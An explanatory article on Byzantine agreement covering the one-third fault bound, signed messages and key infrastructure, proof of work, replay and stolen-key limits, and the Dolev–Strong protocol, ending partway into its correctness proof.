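# Signed messages and authenticated Byzantine agreement beyond the one-third bound

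## Broadcast, consensus and the one-third bound

Byzantine agreement is a distributed computing problem in which a group of computers must settle on one value by exchanging messages. Some members may be faulty and send false or contradictory messages, and nobody knows which members are faulty. The central result, proved by Pease, Shostak and Lamport in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), is that the honest members can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of the group is faulty. Digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, loosen that limit. If messages are signed and arrive on time, one member can announce a value consistently to the rest, however many members are faulty. When each member starts with its own value, agreement still requires an honest majority.

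Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, traces the problem to altimeter readings on aircraft, where one of the altimeters might fail. In his note on the 1980 paper, Lamport credits the problem's formulation to the people working on SIFT, a project at the research institute SRI to build a fault-tolerant aircraft computer. He adds that until then, people generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate one fault.

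Two correct processors can outnumber a faulty one and still disagree, because the faulty one can send each of them a different value. Suppose three processors compare clocks. A reads 10 and B reads 12, while the faulty C sends 5 to A and 17 to B. If A and B each take the average of the three readings, A gets 9 and B gets 13. If they take the median, A gets 10 and B gets 12. Having all the processors read the input from one shared wire doesn't solve the problem either, as Lamport, Shostak and Pease pointed out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A faulty input unit can put a marginal signal on the wire, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1.

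### The generals and the definitions

The 1982 paper named the problem and framed it as a story about Byzantine generals, though Lynch recalls that an earlier manuscript had Albanian ones. Several divisions of the Byzantine army camp around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

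A "bad" plan is hard to define, so Lamport and colleagues avoid defining it. Each general sends the others an opinion, attack or retreat, and every general then follows the majority. A few traitors can tip that vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case neither plan is bad. For this to work, all loyal generals must count the same list of opinions, and the list must include every loyal general's true opinion. This task splits into n smaller ones, one for each general, in which that general acts as commander and sends an order to the others, who act as lieutenants.

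A party is one participant in the protocol, whether a general, a processor or a piece of software, and n is the number of parties. An honest party follows the protocol. A faulty party, or traitor, may deviate from it in any way, including staying silent, following the protocol for a while, and colluding with other faulty parties. The protocol must tolerate up to t faulty parties.

Every pair of parties has a direct link. Lamport and colleagues assume that messages on it arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that the receiver can detect when an expected message has not arrived. A link on which the receiver knows the sender is called an authenticated channel. Over such a channel, B can be certain that a message came from A but cannot prove it to C.

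Noticing a missing message requires some promise about time. In a synchronous network every message between honest parties arrives within a known time, so the parties can work in rounds. In each round a party sends messages based on what it has received so far, and all of them arrive before the next round begins. If nothing comes from some party, the receiver fills in a default value and carries on. (Partially synchronous networks, whose delays have no bound that the parties can rely on from the start, have limits of their own.)

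On this footing there are three problems to tell apart.

- In broadcast, one named sender has a value. All honest parties must output the same value, and if the sender is honest it must be the sender's value.
- In consensus, every party has an input. All honest parties must output the same value, and if all honest inputs are equal it must be that input.
- In interactive consistency, every party has an input and outputs a list of n values. All honest parties must output the same list, with each honest party's true input in its place.

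In all three, every honest party must eventually finish. The requirement of a common output is called consistency, or agreement, and the requirement that ties the output to the honest parties' inputs is called validity. Either is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is hard. Parties can achieve consistency by always outputting 0, and validity in a broadcast by outputting whatever the sender sent them.

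Validity allows any common output, including a default value, when the sender in a broadcast is faulty or when the honest inputs to a consensus differ. The honest parties also need not identify the traitors.

A faulty party's characteristic attack is equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages to different parties where the protocol allows only one. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words. *On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Setups* (2021) adds that each conflicting message looks valid on its own. In the clock example, 5 and 17 are both possible readings. A and B can detect the equivocation only by comparing the readings they received, and each then has to trust the other's report.

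### Two terms with two meanings each

The literature uses "Byzantine agreement" for both broadcast and consensus. Dolev and colleagues (1982) use it for a kind of guaranteed multicast of one value, which is broadcast. Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, uses it for the problem in which every party has an input, which is consensus. Abraham, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited*, treat it as one problem with two versions. "Interactive consistency" also has two meanings. In 1980 it meant agreement on the whole list, but *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) uses it for the two conditions on a single commander's order.

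Abraham and colleagues note that, in a synchronous network with signatures, consensus tolerates a faulty minority, whereas broadcast tolerates up to n − 1 faulty parties. The claim that signatures raise the limit to one half is therefore true only for consensus.

"Authenticated" can mean that parties can sign messages, or only that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, and both meanings can appear in one paper. *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (Dufay and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses the first meaning when it contrasts an "unauthenticated setting", where the limit is t < n/3, with an "authenticated setting", where it is t < n/2. A few pages later, it uses the second meaning to describe its channels. *Optimal Communication Complexity of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* (2020) uses the word to refer to signatures. *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement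 Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* (2026) assumes authenticated channels but no setup, and therefore no signatures. Authenticated channels alone do not lift the one-third bound, which the research blog Decentralized Thoughts states for exactly that kind of network.

### Turning one problem into the other

When a majority is honest, a protocol for either broadcast or consensus yields a protocol for the other. Katz gives both constructions.

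To get consensus from broadcast, each party broadcasts its input, then outputs the majority value, or a fixed default if there is none. Since every broadcast is consistent, all honest parties end up with the same list of n values and compute the same output. If all honest inputs equal v, at least n − t entries in the list are v. When t < n/2, that is more than half of them, so the output is v. For example, if two of five parties are faulty, three honest votes for 1 are always a majority. If two of four are faulty, the faulty parties can both broadcast 0 against the two honest 1s. The honest parties still agree with each other, but the tie makes them output the default, which may not be 1.

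Building broadcast from consensus takes less overhead than the reverse. The sender sends its value to everyone, and the parties run consensus on what they received. If the sender is honest, all honest parties start with the same input, so by validity they output that value. If the sender is faulty, honest parties may start with different inputs, but consensus still ensures that they output the same value.

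This second construction is useful for proving impossibility. If a protocol achieved consensus with a third of the parties faulty, adding one round at the start would turn it into a broadcast protocol with the same tolerance. Proving that no such broadcast protocol exists therefore rules out the consensus protocol too.

### Three generals, one traitor

In the smallest case, a commander and two lieutenants exchange unsigned messages, and one of the three is a traitor. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying.

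The commander may be loyal and have sent "attack" to both lieutenants, in which case Lieutenant 2 is lying and validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Or the commander may be the traitor and have sent "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who is faithfully passing on the order. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages in both cases and must act the same way in both, so Lieutenant 1 attacks in the second case too.

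In the second case, Lieutenant 2 receives "retreat" from the commander and a report of "attack" from Lieutenant 1. The commander might be loyal and Lieutenant 1 the liar, so by the same reasoning Lieutenant 2 must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. Proof of what the commander told Lieutenant 1 would resolve the conflict, but an authenticated channel gives Lieutenant 1 no proof to pass on.

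This argument is persuasive, but Lamport and colleagues tell the reader to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning". They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal argument was more likely to lead to errors. The story covers only one exchange of orders and one of reports, so it does not rule out a protocol in which the generals question each other for a hundred rounds until the traitor makes a mistake.

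### The proof by imitation

A rigorous proof has to cover every possible protocol, including those nobody has thought of. Pease and colleagues gave one in 1980. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) found a much shorter one in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, and Roughgarden (2021) walks through it for broadcast in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3*. Since all we can do with an unknown protocol is run it, the shorter proof runs it in an unusual arrangement.

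Suppose a protocol achieves broadcast among a sender A and two receivers B and C, whichever one of the three is faulty. The protocol consists of three programs, one for each party. Take two copies of each program and connect the six in a ring, in the order A, B, C′, A′, B′, C and back to A. Each copy is then connected to one copy of each of the other two programs, as in the original protocol. Give A the input 0 and A′ the input 1, and run all six.

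The protocol's guarantees cover only three-party runs, so they don't apply directly to the ring. But for each of the three pairs of neighbours in the table below, there is a three-party run in which those two are the honest parties and the faulty party privately runs the other four programs.

| Honest parties | Faulty party | Programs the faulty party runs | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C′ | the sender | A, C, B′, A′ | B and C′ output the same value (consistency) |
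| A and B | receiver C | C, B′, A′, C′ | B outputs 0, the input of A (validity) |
| A′ and C′ | receiver B | B, A, C, B′ | C′ outputs 1, the input of A′ (validity) |

In the first row, the faulty sender sends B the messages of its copy A and sends C′ the messages of its copy A′. It delivers their replies to the matching copies. Messages among the four copies stay on the sender's machine. In every round, B receives exactly what it would receive in the ring. It runs the same program from the same starting information, so it produces the same output in both cases. The same holds for C′ and for the honest pairs in the other two rows.

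All three conclusions therefore hold in the ring. B outputs 0, C′ outputs 1, and the two outputs are equal. This is a contradiction, so the protocol cannot exist, however many rounds it takes. In terms of the generals, the first row describes a treacherous commander, and the other two describe a loyal commander with a lying lieutenant.

Roughgarden considers only deterministic protocols, but according to Decentralized Thoughts the bound also covers randomised protocols, even those that may fail with some small constant probability. The blog also applies the argument directly to consensus, with three programs in the ring starting from 1 and three from 0. Katz adds that the result still holds if the links are private and if the adversary has to choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts.

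### Larger groups

The general bound follows from the three-party case. Suppose a protocol tolerated t traitors among n parties, with n ≥ 3 and n ≤ 3t. Because n ≤ 3t, the parties can be divided into three groups of at most t each. Let three new parties each play all the members of one group, with the party that plays the original sender's group as the new sender. If one of the three is faulty, at most t of the original parties misbehave, which the protocol tolerates by assumption. Each honest player outputs whatever its group members output. This gives a three-party broadcast that tolerates one traitor, which the ring argument has just shown to be impossible. With six parties and two traitors, the groups are three pairs. With seven parties and two traitors, the construction fails because one group would need at least three members.

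Requiring only approximate agreement does not remove the one-third bound. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who need only attack within ten minutes of each other and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he names. Three generals could use any such protocol to reach exact agreement. The commander names 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other lieutenant and copies that decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants hold times at most ten minutes apart, so they cannot choose opposite orders at the first step. Since exact agreement is impossible for three generals with one traitor, approximate agreement is too, and the grouping argument extends this result to larger armies.

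The bound is tight, since 3t + 1 parties are enough. The 1980 paper shows how four parties cope with one traitor. In the first round each party sends its value to the other three, and in the second round each reports what it received. An honest party then has three reports of any other party q's value, one from q and two from the remaining parties. It records the value that at least two of them share, or a blank if all three differ. If q is honest, its report and that of the other honest party agree, and they outvote the traitor. If q is the traitor, the other three are honest and truthfully pass on what q told them, so they all hold the same three reports and record the same result.

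For larger groups, Katz describes a protocol by Berman, Garay and Perry that reaches consensus on a single bit in t + 1 phases, each with a different party as "king". In every phase, the parties exchange their current values, then tell each other which value had strong support. A party keeps its value if at least n − t parties report strong support for it, and otherwise takes the king's value. If the honest parties already agree, they all see that support and ignore the king. If they disagree, they reach agreement by the first phase with an honest king, and at least one of the t + 1 kings must be honest.

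An honest king gets all honest parties to agree, provided that any party that keeps its own value has the same value as the king. Of the n − t reports of that value that such a party saw, at least n − 2t came from honest parties, which reported the same value to the king. This number exceeds t exactly when t < n/3, the one-third bound, and that is enough to ensure that the king holds the same value.

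### The step that needs imitation

In the impossibility proof, the faulty party can run the programs of honest parties and produce every message that they would have produced. Without signatures, it only needs to know the protocol to do this. If each party instead signs its messages with a private key and all parties know each other's public keys, the faulty sender in the first row of the table can't complete the simulation, because it would have to produce signed messages from B′ and C, whose private keys it doesn't have.

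A smaller ring, which Katz uses, shows more exactly what the traitor has to forge. Its four programs are two copies of the sender, with inputs 0 and 1, and one copy of each receiver. A faulty sender runs only two copies of its own program, so signatures would not hinder it. But a faulty receiver has to run a copy of the honest sender with the opposite input and pass off that copy's messages as the real sender's. The lieutenant does the same when he reports "he said 'retreat'" about a commander who said "attack".

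Decentralized Thoughts states that, in general, the one-third bound holds whenever the adversary can simulate n + t parties. Keys can prevent this, and the blog notes that proof of work can too. Participants in proof-of-work systems such as Bitcoin must solve puzzles that require a lot of computation, so an adversary with limited computing power cannot simulate that many parties. Agreement is then possible with more than a third of the parties faulty, even without a list of public keys.

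Pease and colleagues had already noted in 1980 that their impossibility result depends on the assumption that a faulty processor may withhold what it has received from others or pass on fabricated values. They then ruled out only the fabrication. A faulty processor could still lie about its own value and refuse to relay anything, but it could not alter a relayed value without exposing itself as faulty. Under this restriction, they found a procedure that achieves interactive consistency for any number of faulty processors.

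## What a signature adds, and the key list it needs

The 1980 paper simply ruled out the fabrication of relayed values. Two years later, Lamport and colleagues replaced that ban with an assumption about signed messages, which they labelled A4. It has two parts:

- Nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, and any change to the contents of his signed messages can be detected.
- Anyone can verify that a general's signature is authentic.

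The first part protects only loyal generals. Traitors may give each other their keys, so a message with three traitors' signatures may come from only one of them. Signing also doesn't stop a traitor from sending a false report, or from signing "attack" for one general and "retreat" for another.

A digital signature is data that the signer calculates from the message and a secret. Lamport and colleagues point out that no scheme can rule out forgery, because a faulty machine could produce the right data by luck. A designer can only make this very unlikely, and how to do so depends on the kind of fault.

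Multiplication is enough for signing messages if processors only malfunction at random. Each processor has a secret odd number K and signs a message M by calculating M × K modulo P, where P is a large power of two. Another processor checks the signature by multiplying it by the inverse of K modulo P, which gives back M. For example, with P = 16 and K = 3, the message 5 has the signature 15. The inverse of 3 is 11, and 15 × 11 = 165, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 16. A processor that malfunctions at random has about one chance in P of producing the right signature.

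This scheme fails against a malicious processor, because anyone who knows the inverse of K can easily calculate K and forge signatures. Protection against malice requires public-key cryptography, in which a private key makes signatures, a public key checks them, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. More precisely, Katz assumes that the adversary has limited computing power and only a negligible chance of forging an honest party's signature on a message that the party has not already signed.

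### Proof that the receiver can pass on

Over an authenticated channel, B knows that a message came from A. A signature also lets B show the message to C, who can check that it came from A without trusting B. This property is called transferability. Borcherding's *Partially Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* describes it as a node's ability to prove to others that it received a certain message from a certain node.

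One common way to build an authenticated channel is to give each pair of parties a shared secret key, a method Gordon, Katz and colleagues mention in *Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure*. A uses the key to calculate a tag for each message, and B uses the same key to check it. B knows that a correct tag came from A, since only A and B have the key and B did not make the tag. But C can't tell whether A or B made it. If A signs its messages instead, B can check the signatures but cannot produce them.

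If every message is signed, the protocol no longer needs a separate assumption that the receiver knows who sent it, because an impostor would have to forge a signature. Broken communication lines also do less harm. Lamport and colleagues note that, with unsigned messages, the other processors can't distinguish a faulty line from a faulty processor at one end, so broken lines count towards the fault limit. With signed messages, receivers can discard corrupted messages, so a faulty line has the same effect as a missing one. A message can still get through by another route, as long as the nonfaulty processors on that route pass it on.

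### Three generals with signatures

Take the commander and two lieutenants again, with one traitor among them. The commander now signs his order, and each lieutenant forwards the signed order to the other. Each lieutenant then looks at all the orders he has received that carry the commander's valid signature. If they all give the same order, he obeys it. If there are conflicting orders, or none at all, he retreats. (Any other fixed rule for conflicting orders would do, provided both lieutenants use it.)

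Suppose the commander is the traitor and signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2. After the lieutenants exchange messages, both hold both orders, and both retreat. They also know the commander is a traitor, since nobody else could have signed the two orders. If he sends a signed order to only one of them, that lieutenant forwards it and they both obey it.

Now suppose the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. Lieutenant 1 has a signed order to attack. Lieutenant 2 can claim that the commander ordered a retreat, but can't produce that order with the commander's signature, so Lieutenant 1 ignores the claim and attacks. Lieutenant 1 also attacks if Lieutenant 2 sends nothing. Signatures therefore let one loyal general expose a commander who gives conflicting orders, and they prevent a traitor from framing a loyal commander.

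The simulation proof fails at the step where a faulty receiver imitates the honest sender, because the receiver doesn't have the sender's private key. The proof therefore no longer shows that one receiver must output 0 and the other must output 1. The case of the faulty sender still holds, but it shows only that the two receivers must agree, which is not a contradiction.

### Why everyone needs the same key list

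To check a signature, a party needs the signer's public key. Katz assumes that every party holds the same list of all the parties' public keys before the protocol starts. This shared list is often called a public-key infrastructure, or PKI. The traitors' entries don't have to be well formed, as long as all honest parties hold the same ones. Gordon and colleagues let traitors choose their public keys however they like, even after seeing everyone else's.

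Borcherding, in *Levels of Authentication in Distributed Agreement*, examines what happens if the parties haven't agreed on the keys. Suppose each party hands out its public key and answers a challenge to prove that it holds the matching private key. This prevents a traitor from claiming an honest party's key as its own, but the traitor can still give different keys to different parties.

A treacherous commander can exploit this by giving each lieutenant a different key. He signs "attack" with the first key for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" with the second for Lieutenant 2. When Lieutenant 2 forwards his order, Lieutenant 1 finds that the signature doesn't match the key he has for the commander. He can't tell whether the commander handed out two keys or Lieutenant 2 invented a key and signed "retreat" himself, so he is in the same position as in the unsigned case. Borcherding proves that broadcast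 is again impossible if a third of the parties are faulty, however many rounds the protocol takes, so unforgeable signatures alone don't raise the limit.

In an intermediate case, honest parties never hold different keys for the same party, but some may have no key for a traitor. Borcherding shows that broadcast is then possible if a majority of the parties are honest. Crusader agreement, a weaker task, is possible with any number of traitors. An honest party may conclude that the sender is faulty instead of outputting a value, but all honest parties that output a value must output the same one. This takes two rounds. The sender signs its value and sends it to everyone, then every party that recognises the signature forwards the message. A party that never recognised the sender's signature, or that has seen two different signed values, declares the sender faulty.

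Setting up the key list is itself an agreement problem. If fewer than a third of the parties are faulty at the start, they can use an unsigned protocol to agree on the keys. After that, broadcasts stay consistent no matter how many parties become faulty. If a third or more may be faulty from the start, the list has to come from outside. Borcherding suggests a trusted person who travels from site to site, or a trusted server. But if the server is still running when the protocol starts, it can also help the parties agree directly, so they need signatures much less.

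Some systems register keys for only some of their members. In many blockchains, for example, the validators that propose and vote on blocks have registered keys, while other participants can come and go without any. Lenzen, Loss and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting*, work out how many faults such a group can tolerate when s of its n members are registered:

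- Consensus is possible exactly when t is smaller than the larger of s/2 and n/3. The same limit applies to broadcast by an unregistered sender.
- Broadcast by a registered sender is possible when 3t < n + 2s. No deterministic protocol can do better, apart from special cases with very few unregistered parties.

In a group of twelve with six registered members, consensus tolerates three traitors, the same number as with no keys. Broadcast from a registered sender tolerates seven. If all six registered members are traitors, at most one of the other six is a traitor, and those six can agree among themselves without signatures. If at least one registered member is honest, it can add its own signature to the sender's value and pass it on in a form everyone else will accept.

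### Proof of work without a key list

Other systems cannot have a key list in advance because anyone can join at any time. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2021) calls these systems "permissionless". Participants can use as many identities as they like, so a protocol cannot usefully rely on a limit on the number of faulty identities. Bitcoin instead relies on a limit on the faulty participants' share of the total computing power.

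Proof of work uses this limit to make imitation harder. Suppose three parties each have one equally fast computer, one party is faulty, and each message must come with the solution to a puzzle that takes one computer a whole round to solve. The simulation proof requires the faulty party to run four programs, which would take the work of four computers in every round, but it has only one. The puzzles must depend on an unpredictable random starting value, as Decentralized Thoughts notes of Bitcoin's protocol. Otherwise the faulty party could solve them in advance.

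Proof of work is a weaker substitute for a key list. With a list, deterministic protocols can guarantee a consistent broadcast as long as no signature is forged. Lewis-Pye proves that no deterministic protocol can do this in a permissionless system, however small the adversary's share of the resources, even if all messages arrive on time, so some chance of failure always remains. If the parties can't rely on a bound on message delays from the start, proof of work can't provide even a probabilistic solution.

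### Signatures from another run

Even with a shared key list, a traitor can copy a signature it has already seen. Katz's definition rules out forgeries only on messages the honest party has never signed. Lamport and colleagues warn that a general should never have to sign the same message twice. If the generals use the protocol repeatedly, they should add a sequence number to each value so that an old "attack" can't pass for a new one.

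Suppose a loyal commander runs two broadcasts at the same time without numbering them, ordering "attack" in the first and "retreat" in the second. Lieutenant 2, a traitor, cannot forge the commander's signature, but he can take the signed "retreat" from the second broadcast and forward it to Lieutenant 1 as part of the first. Lieutenant 1 then has two conflicting orders with genuine signatures, so he concludes that the commander is a traitor and retreats, although the order in the first broadcast was to attack.

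Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin (2004), in *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, proved that every signed protocol needs more than two thirds of the parties to be honest if it is to remain secure when just two copies run in parallel. Protocols without signatures have the same requirement.

Running the copies one after another helps, but a deterministic protocol that takes r rounds and tolerates a third or more faulty parties can stay secure for at most 2r − 1 runs, or seven runs if it takes four rounds. Randomised protocols can do better. Lindell and colleagues give one that can run any polynomial number of times in sequence if a majority of the parties are honest, and another that tolerates any number of faulty parties but works only for very small groups.

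All these limits apply when the runs have no shared identifiers. If every run has a unique identifier known to all parties, any polynomial number of runs can take place at once with any number of traitors. If the commander signs "attack, run 1", Lieutenant 2 can't replace it with "retreat, run 2". The parties must agree on the identifiers, because numbering the runs separately doesn't help if one party's run 1 is another's run 2.

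An attacker on the network may be able to mix up runs without controlling the sender or the receiver. Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Composable Byzantine Agreements with Reorder Attacks*, consider an adversary that controls t of n parties and can also swap messages between parallel runs on c of the links between honest parties. The swaps involve no forgery, and every message still travels between the right two parties. They show that consensus against this adversary without shared run identifiers requires both n > 3t and n > 2c + 2t + 1, even with signatures. Ten parties with two traitors can withstand swapping on two links, but not on three.

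### When honest parties' keys leak

The usual analysis counts a party as faulty if someone else can sign in its name, even if the party is following the protocol. For example, an intruder might copy a party's private key and leave, after which the machine is restarted and behaves correctly. The usual guarantees no longer cover that party, so it may output a different value from everyone else, or the others may reject a value that it really sent.

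Gordon and colleagues ask when broadcast can still work for these parties too. They write ta for the number of traitors, and tc for the number of honest parties whose keys the adversary has stolen. If tc is zero, broadcast is possible with any number of traitors. If even one key may be stolen, it is possible exactly when

n > 2ta + min(ta, tc).

With ten parties and no stolen keys, a broadcast can tolerate nine traitors. A single stolen key reduces that to four, since 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 is less than 10, while five traitors would give 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. With two or more stolen keys, the limit is three traitors.

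The sharp drop occurs because a faulty party can again imitate an honest one. Gordon and colleagues prove the limit with the same four-program ring that Katz uses, but the faulty receiver now has the honest sender's private key, so it can run a copy of the sender with the opposite input and sign every message correctly.

Their protocol for the case of four traitors and one stolen key works around this by asking the other parties what the sender told them. Suppose the honest sender's key is the stolen one, and its value is 1. The traitors can forge its signature on 0, so a signed broadcast from the sender alone might look like equivocation. The protocol has three steps:

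1. The sender sends its value directly to each of the other parties over the authenticated channels.
2. Every party, including the sender, makes a signed broadcast of the value it received or, in the sender's case, of its input.
3. The parties ignore any broadcast in which they saw conflicting values signed by the same broadcaster, or no valid value at all. They output whichever value has more of the remaining broadcasts, or 0 in a tie.

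The five honest parties whose keys are safe all broadcast 1, and nobody can spoil their broadcasts. The four traitors can broadcast 0. The sender's broadcast may be spoiled, but 1 still wins by at least five to four. With a second stolen key, only four broadcasts of 1 would be safe, and the traitors could force a tie. If the sender is a traitor, it may send different values in the first step. The honest parties still agree, because they all see the same results from the ten signed broadcasts.

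If there are at least as many stolen keys as traitors, the condition becomes n > 3ta. The parties can then ignore the signatures and run an unsigned protocol. But they need to know in advance which case applies. Except for a few small group sizes, the largest of which is twelve, no single protocol handles every combination of ta and tc that satisfies 2ta + min(ta, tc) < n.

All of this depends on authenticated channels that stay secure when the signing keys leak. Someone who steals a key can sign in its owner's name, but must not be able to send messages over the owner's direct links. Gordon and colleagues say that no meaningful result is possible without this assumption. The 1982 paper says that signatures make a separate check on the sender unnecessary, which is true only while the keys are secret. If a system uses the same key to sign messages and authenticate links, a thief who steals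 that key defeats both protections.

### Attacks on signature schemes

A flaw in the signature scheme itself could expose every party that uses it. If an adversary can forge everyone's signatures, tc includes all the honest parties, and the condition again becomes the one-third bound, n > 3ta, regardless of the key list.

In 2026, AI systems found several new attacks on signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate in a competition run by the US standards institute NIST. An AI model found the attack in about 60 hours of work, with occasional human guidance. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cuts the expected computation needed to recover a key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, and no deployed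 system uses the scheme.

Other results concern signature schemes that are past the candidate stage. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures under 1024-bit RSA keys. Keys of that size are left over from older systems, and RSA keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* on papers from Anthropic that include a new method for attacking the signature standard ML-DSA with a quantum computer. The method poses no immediate threat because it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

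Given these results, A4 is still a reasonable assumption for parties that use current schemes with adequate key sizes, but it is less certain than it was. Stone (2026) reports in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* that in early December 2026, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

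Programming errors can make forgery possible even when the mathematics is sound. Anthropic also reports that its model found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries. Such an error may expose only the parties that run the affected software, the situation Gordon and colleagues analyse. In a group of ten, one honest party with a faulty library reduces the number of traitors a broadcast can tolerate from nine to four.

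## The Dolev–Strong protocol step by step

The signed exchange among three generals has no deadline for an order to arrive, so a treacherous commander can make the lieutenants disagree. Dolev and Strong (1982) fixed this in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* with a protocol that works for any number of traitors. It assumes a synchronous network, unforgeable signatures and a shared list of keys.

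### The last-round attack

Decentralized Thoughts describes the generals' exchange as a two-round protocol for one traitor. The sender sends its signed value in round 1, and everyone forwards it in round 2. As before, a party that has seen exactly one signed value outputs it, and any other party outputs a default.

Forwarding exposes a sender that signs two values in round 1. But a faulty sender can stay silent in round 1 and send its signed value to a single honest party in round 2, the last round. That party has seen exactly one value and outputs it, but has no chance to forward it. The other honest parties have therefore seen no value and output the default. Adding a third round doesn't help, because the sender can then wait until round 3.

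With only one traitor, an easy fix is for honest parties to ignore anything that comes directly from the sender after round 1, as *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #2* (Roughgarden, 2021) points out. If the sender is the traitor, whoever forwards a value in round 2 is honest and forwards it to everyone.

This fix fails if the sender has an accomplice. The sender privately gives the accomplice a signed value, and in round 2 the accomplice shows it to only one honest party. The message looks to that party like an ordinary forwarded value. An honest party therefore needs a way to tell whether another honest party has already received and forwarded a value that arrives late.

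### One more signature in every round

The protocol fixes this by requiring one more signature each round. In round k, a party accepts a value only if k different parties have signed it, starting with the sender. A party that accepts a value adds its own signature and forwards it in the next round, so any value an honest party forwards has enough signatures.

If the protocol runs for t + 1 rounds, a value needs t + 1 signatures in the last round. The traitors can supply at most t of them, so at least one comes from an honest party. An honest party that signs a value also sends it to everyone. The other honest parties therefore have the value too, so a party that first sees it in the last round can accept it without forwarding it.

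A signature chain is a value signed by the sender and then by a series of other distinct parties. Dolev and Strong say that signatures stop traitors from introducing values the sender never signed and provide a "proof of progress", which shows that other parties relayed the value in earlier rounds. Traitors can sign for each other, so a chain proves progress only if it is long enough that it must contain an honest signature.

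According to Decentralized Thoughts, a message's validity depends partly on when it arrives. For example, a chain with two signatures is valid in round 2 but not in round 3.

In most descriptions the signatures are nested, so each party signs the value together with any signatures already on it. In Katz's version each party signs only the value, and the chain is a set of separate signatures. This works because the protocol depends on who signed, not on the order of signing. But order matters if the parties also want to work out who misbehaved. Gong, Lincoln and Rushby (1995), in *Byzantine Agreement with Authentication*, warn that if swapping two signatures leaves the message unchanged, one traitor can make an honest party look guilty when the sender is also faulty. They add that a chain should name its signers, because otherwise the recipient might have to try every possible sequence of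 signers to check it, and the number of sequences grows exponentially.

### The full protocol

The parties must know t in advance because it sets the number of rounds. Each party other than the sender keeps a set of accepted values, which starts empty.

1. In round 1, the sender signs its value, sends it to all the other parties, and outputs it.
2. At the end of each round k, from 1 to t + 1, every other party checks the messages that have just arrived. It accepts a value if the message carries k valid signatures from distinct parties, with the sender's first and its own not among them. It adds the value to its set, unless the set already contains that value or is full. Two values fill the set.
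3. If a party added a value in round k, and k is at most t, it signs the chain and sends the longer chain to all other parties in round k + 1.
4. After round t + 1, a party with exactly one value in its set outputs that value. A party with no values or two values outputs the default.

Roughgarden's version also accepts chains with more than k signatures in round k. This is harmless because a longer chain still meets the requirement.

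The limit of two values keeps a faulty sender from flooding the network. Without it, the sender could sign thousands of values and the honest parties would have to forward them all. Once a party holds two values signed by the sender, it knows that the sender is faulty and that its own output will be the default, whatever other values arrive.

Forwarding only one value is not enough. Suppose a party accepted "attack" and then "retreat", but forwarded only "attack". It would output the default, while another honest party might have accepted only "attack" and would output that. Forwarding both values ensures that the other honest parties also accept two.

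Roughgarden shows that settling conflicts by majority vote, instead of falling back on a default, can fail with two faulty parties and a single round of forwarding. Suppose there are six parties, and the sender and one accomplice are faulty. The sender signs 0 for two of the honest parties and 1 for the other two, and gives the accomplice both signed values. The accomplice then forwards the 0 to the pair that already has 0, and the 1 to the pair that already has 1. Each member of the first pair counts three votes for 0 (from the sender, its partner and the accomplice) and two for 1. Each member of the other pair counts three votes for 1 and two for 0, so the two pairs choose different values. Under the Dolev–Strong rule, all four would choose the default because they had seen both values, regardless of the vote counts.

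The default can be any fixed output. Dolev and Strong use a special value that means the sender is faulty, and Katz uses 0. In Roughgarden's blockchain example, the parties take turns broadcasting lists of transactions, and the default is an empty list. A faulty sender can waste its turn, but the next party then broadcasts its own list. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) uses the protocol in a similar way to repair a blockchain whose honest participants have recorded conflicting histories. A leader broadcasts a proposal for a new starting block, and if the honest participants don't agree on one, another leader tries.

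### Why the honest parties agree

Validity is the easier half of the proof. An honest sender signs only its own value v, and nobody can forge its signature, so no valid chain exists for any other value. Because the network is synchronous, every other honest party receives v with the sender's signature in round 1. Each such party's set therefore contains only v, and the party outputs v.

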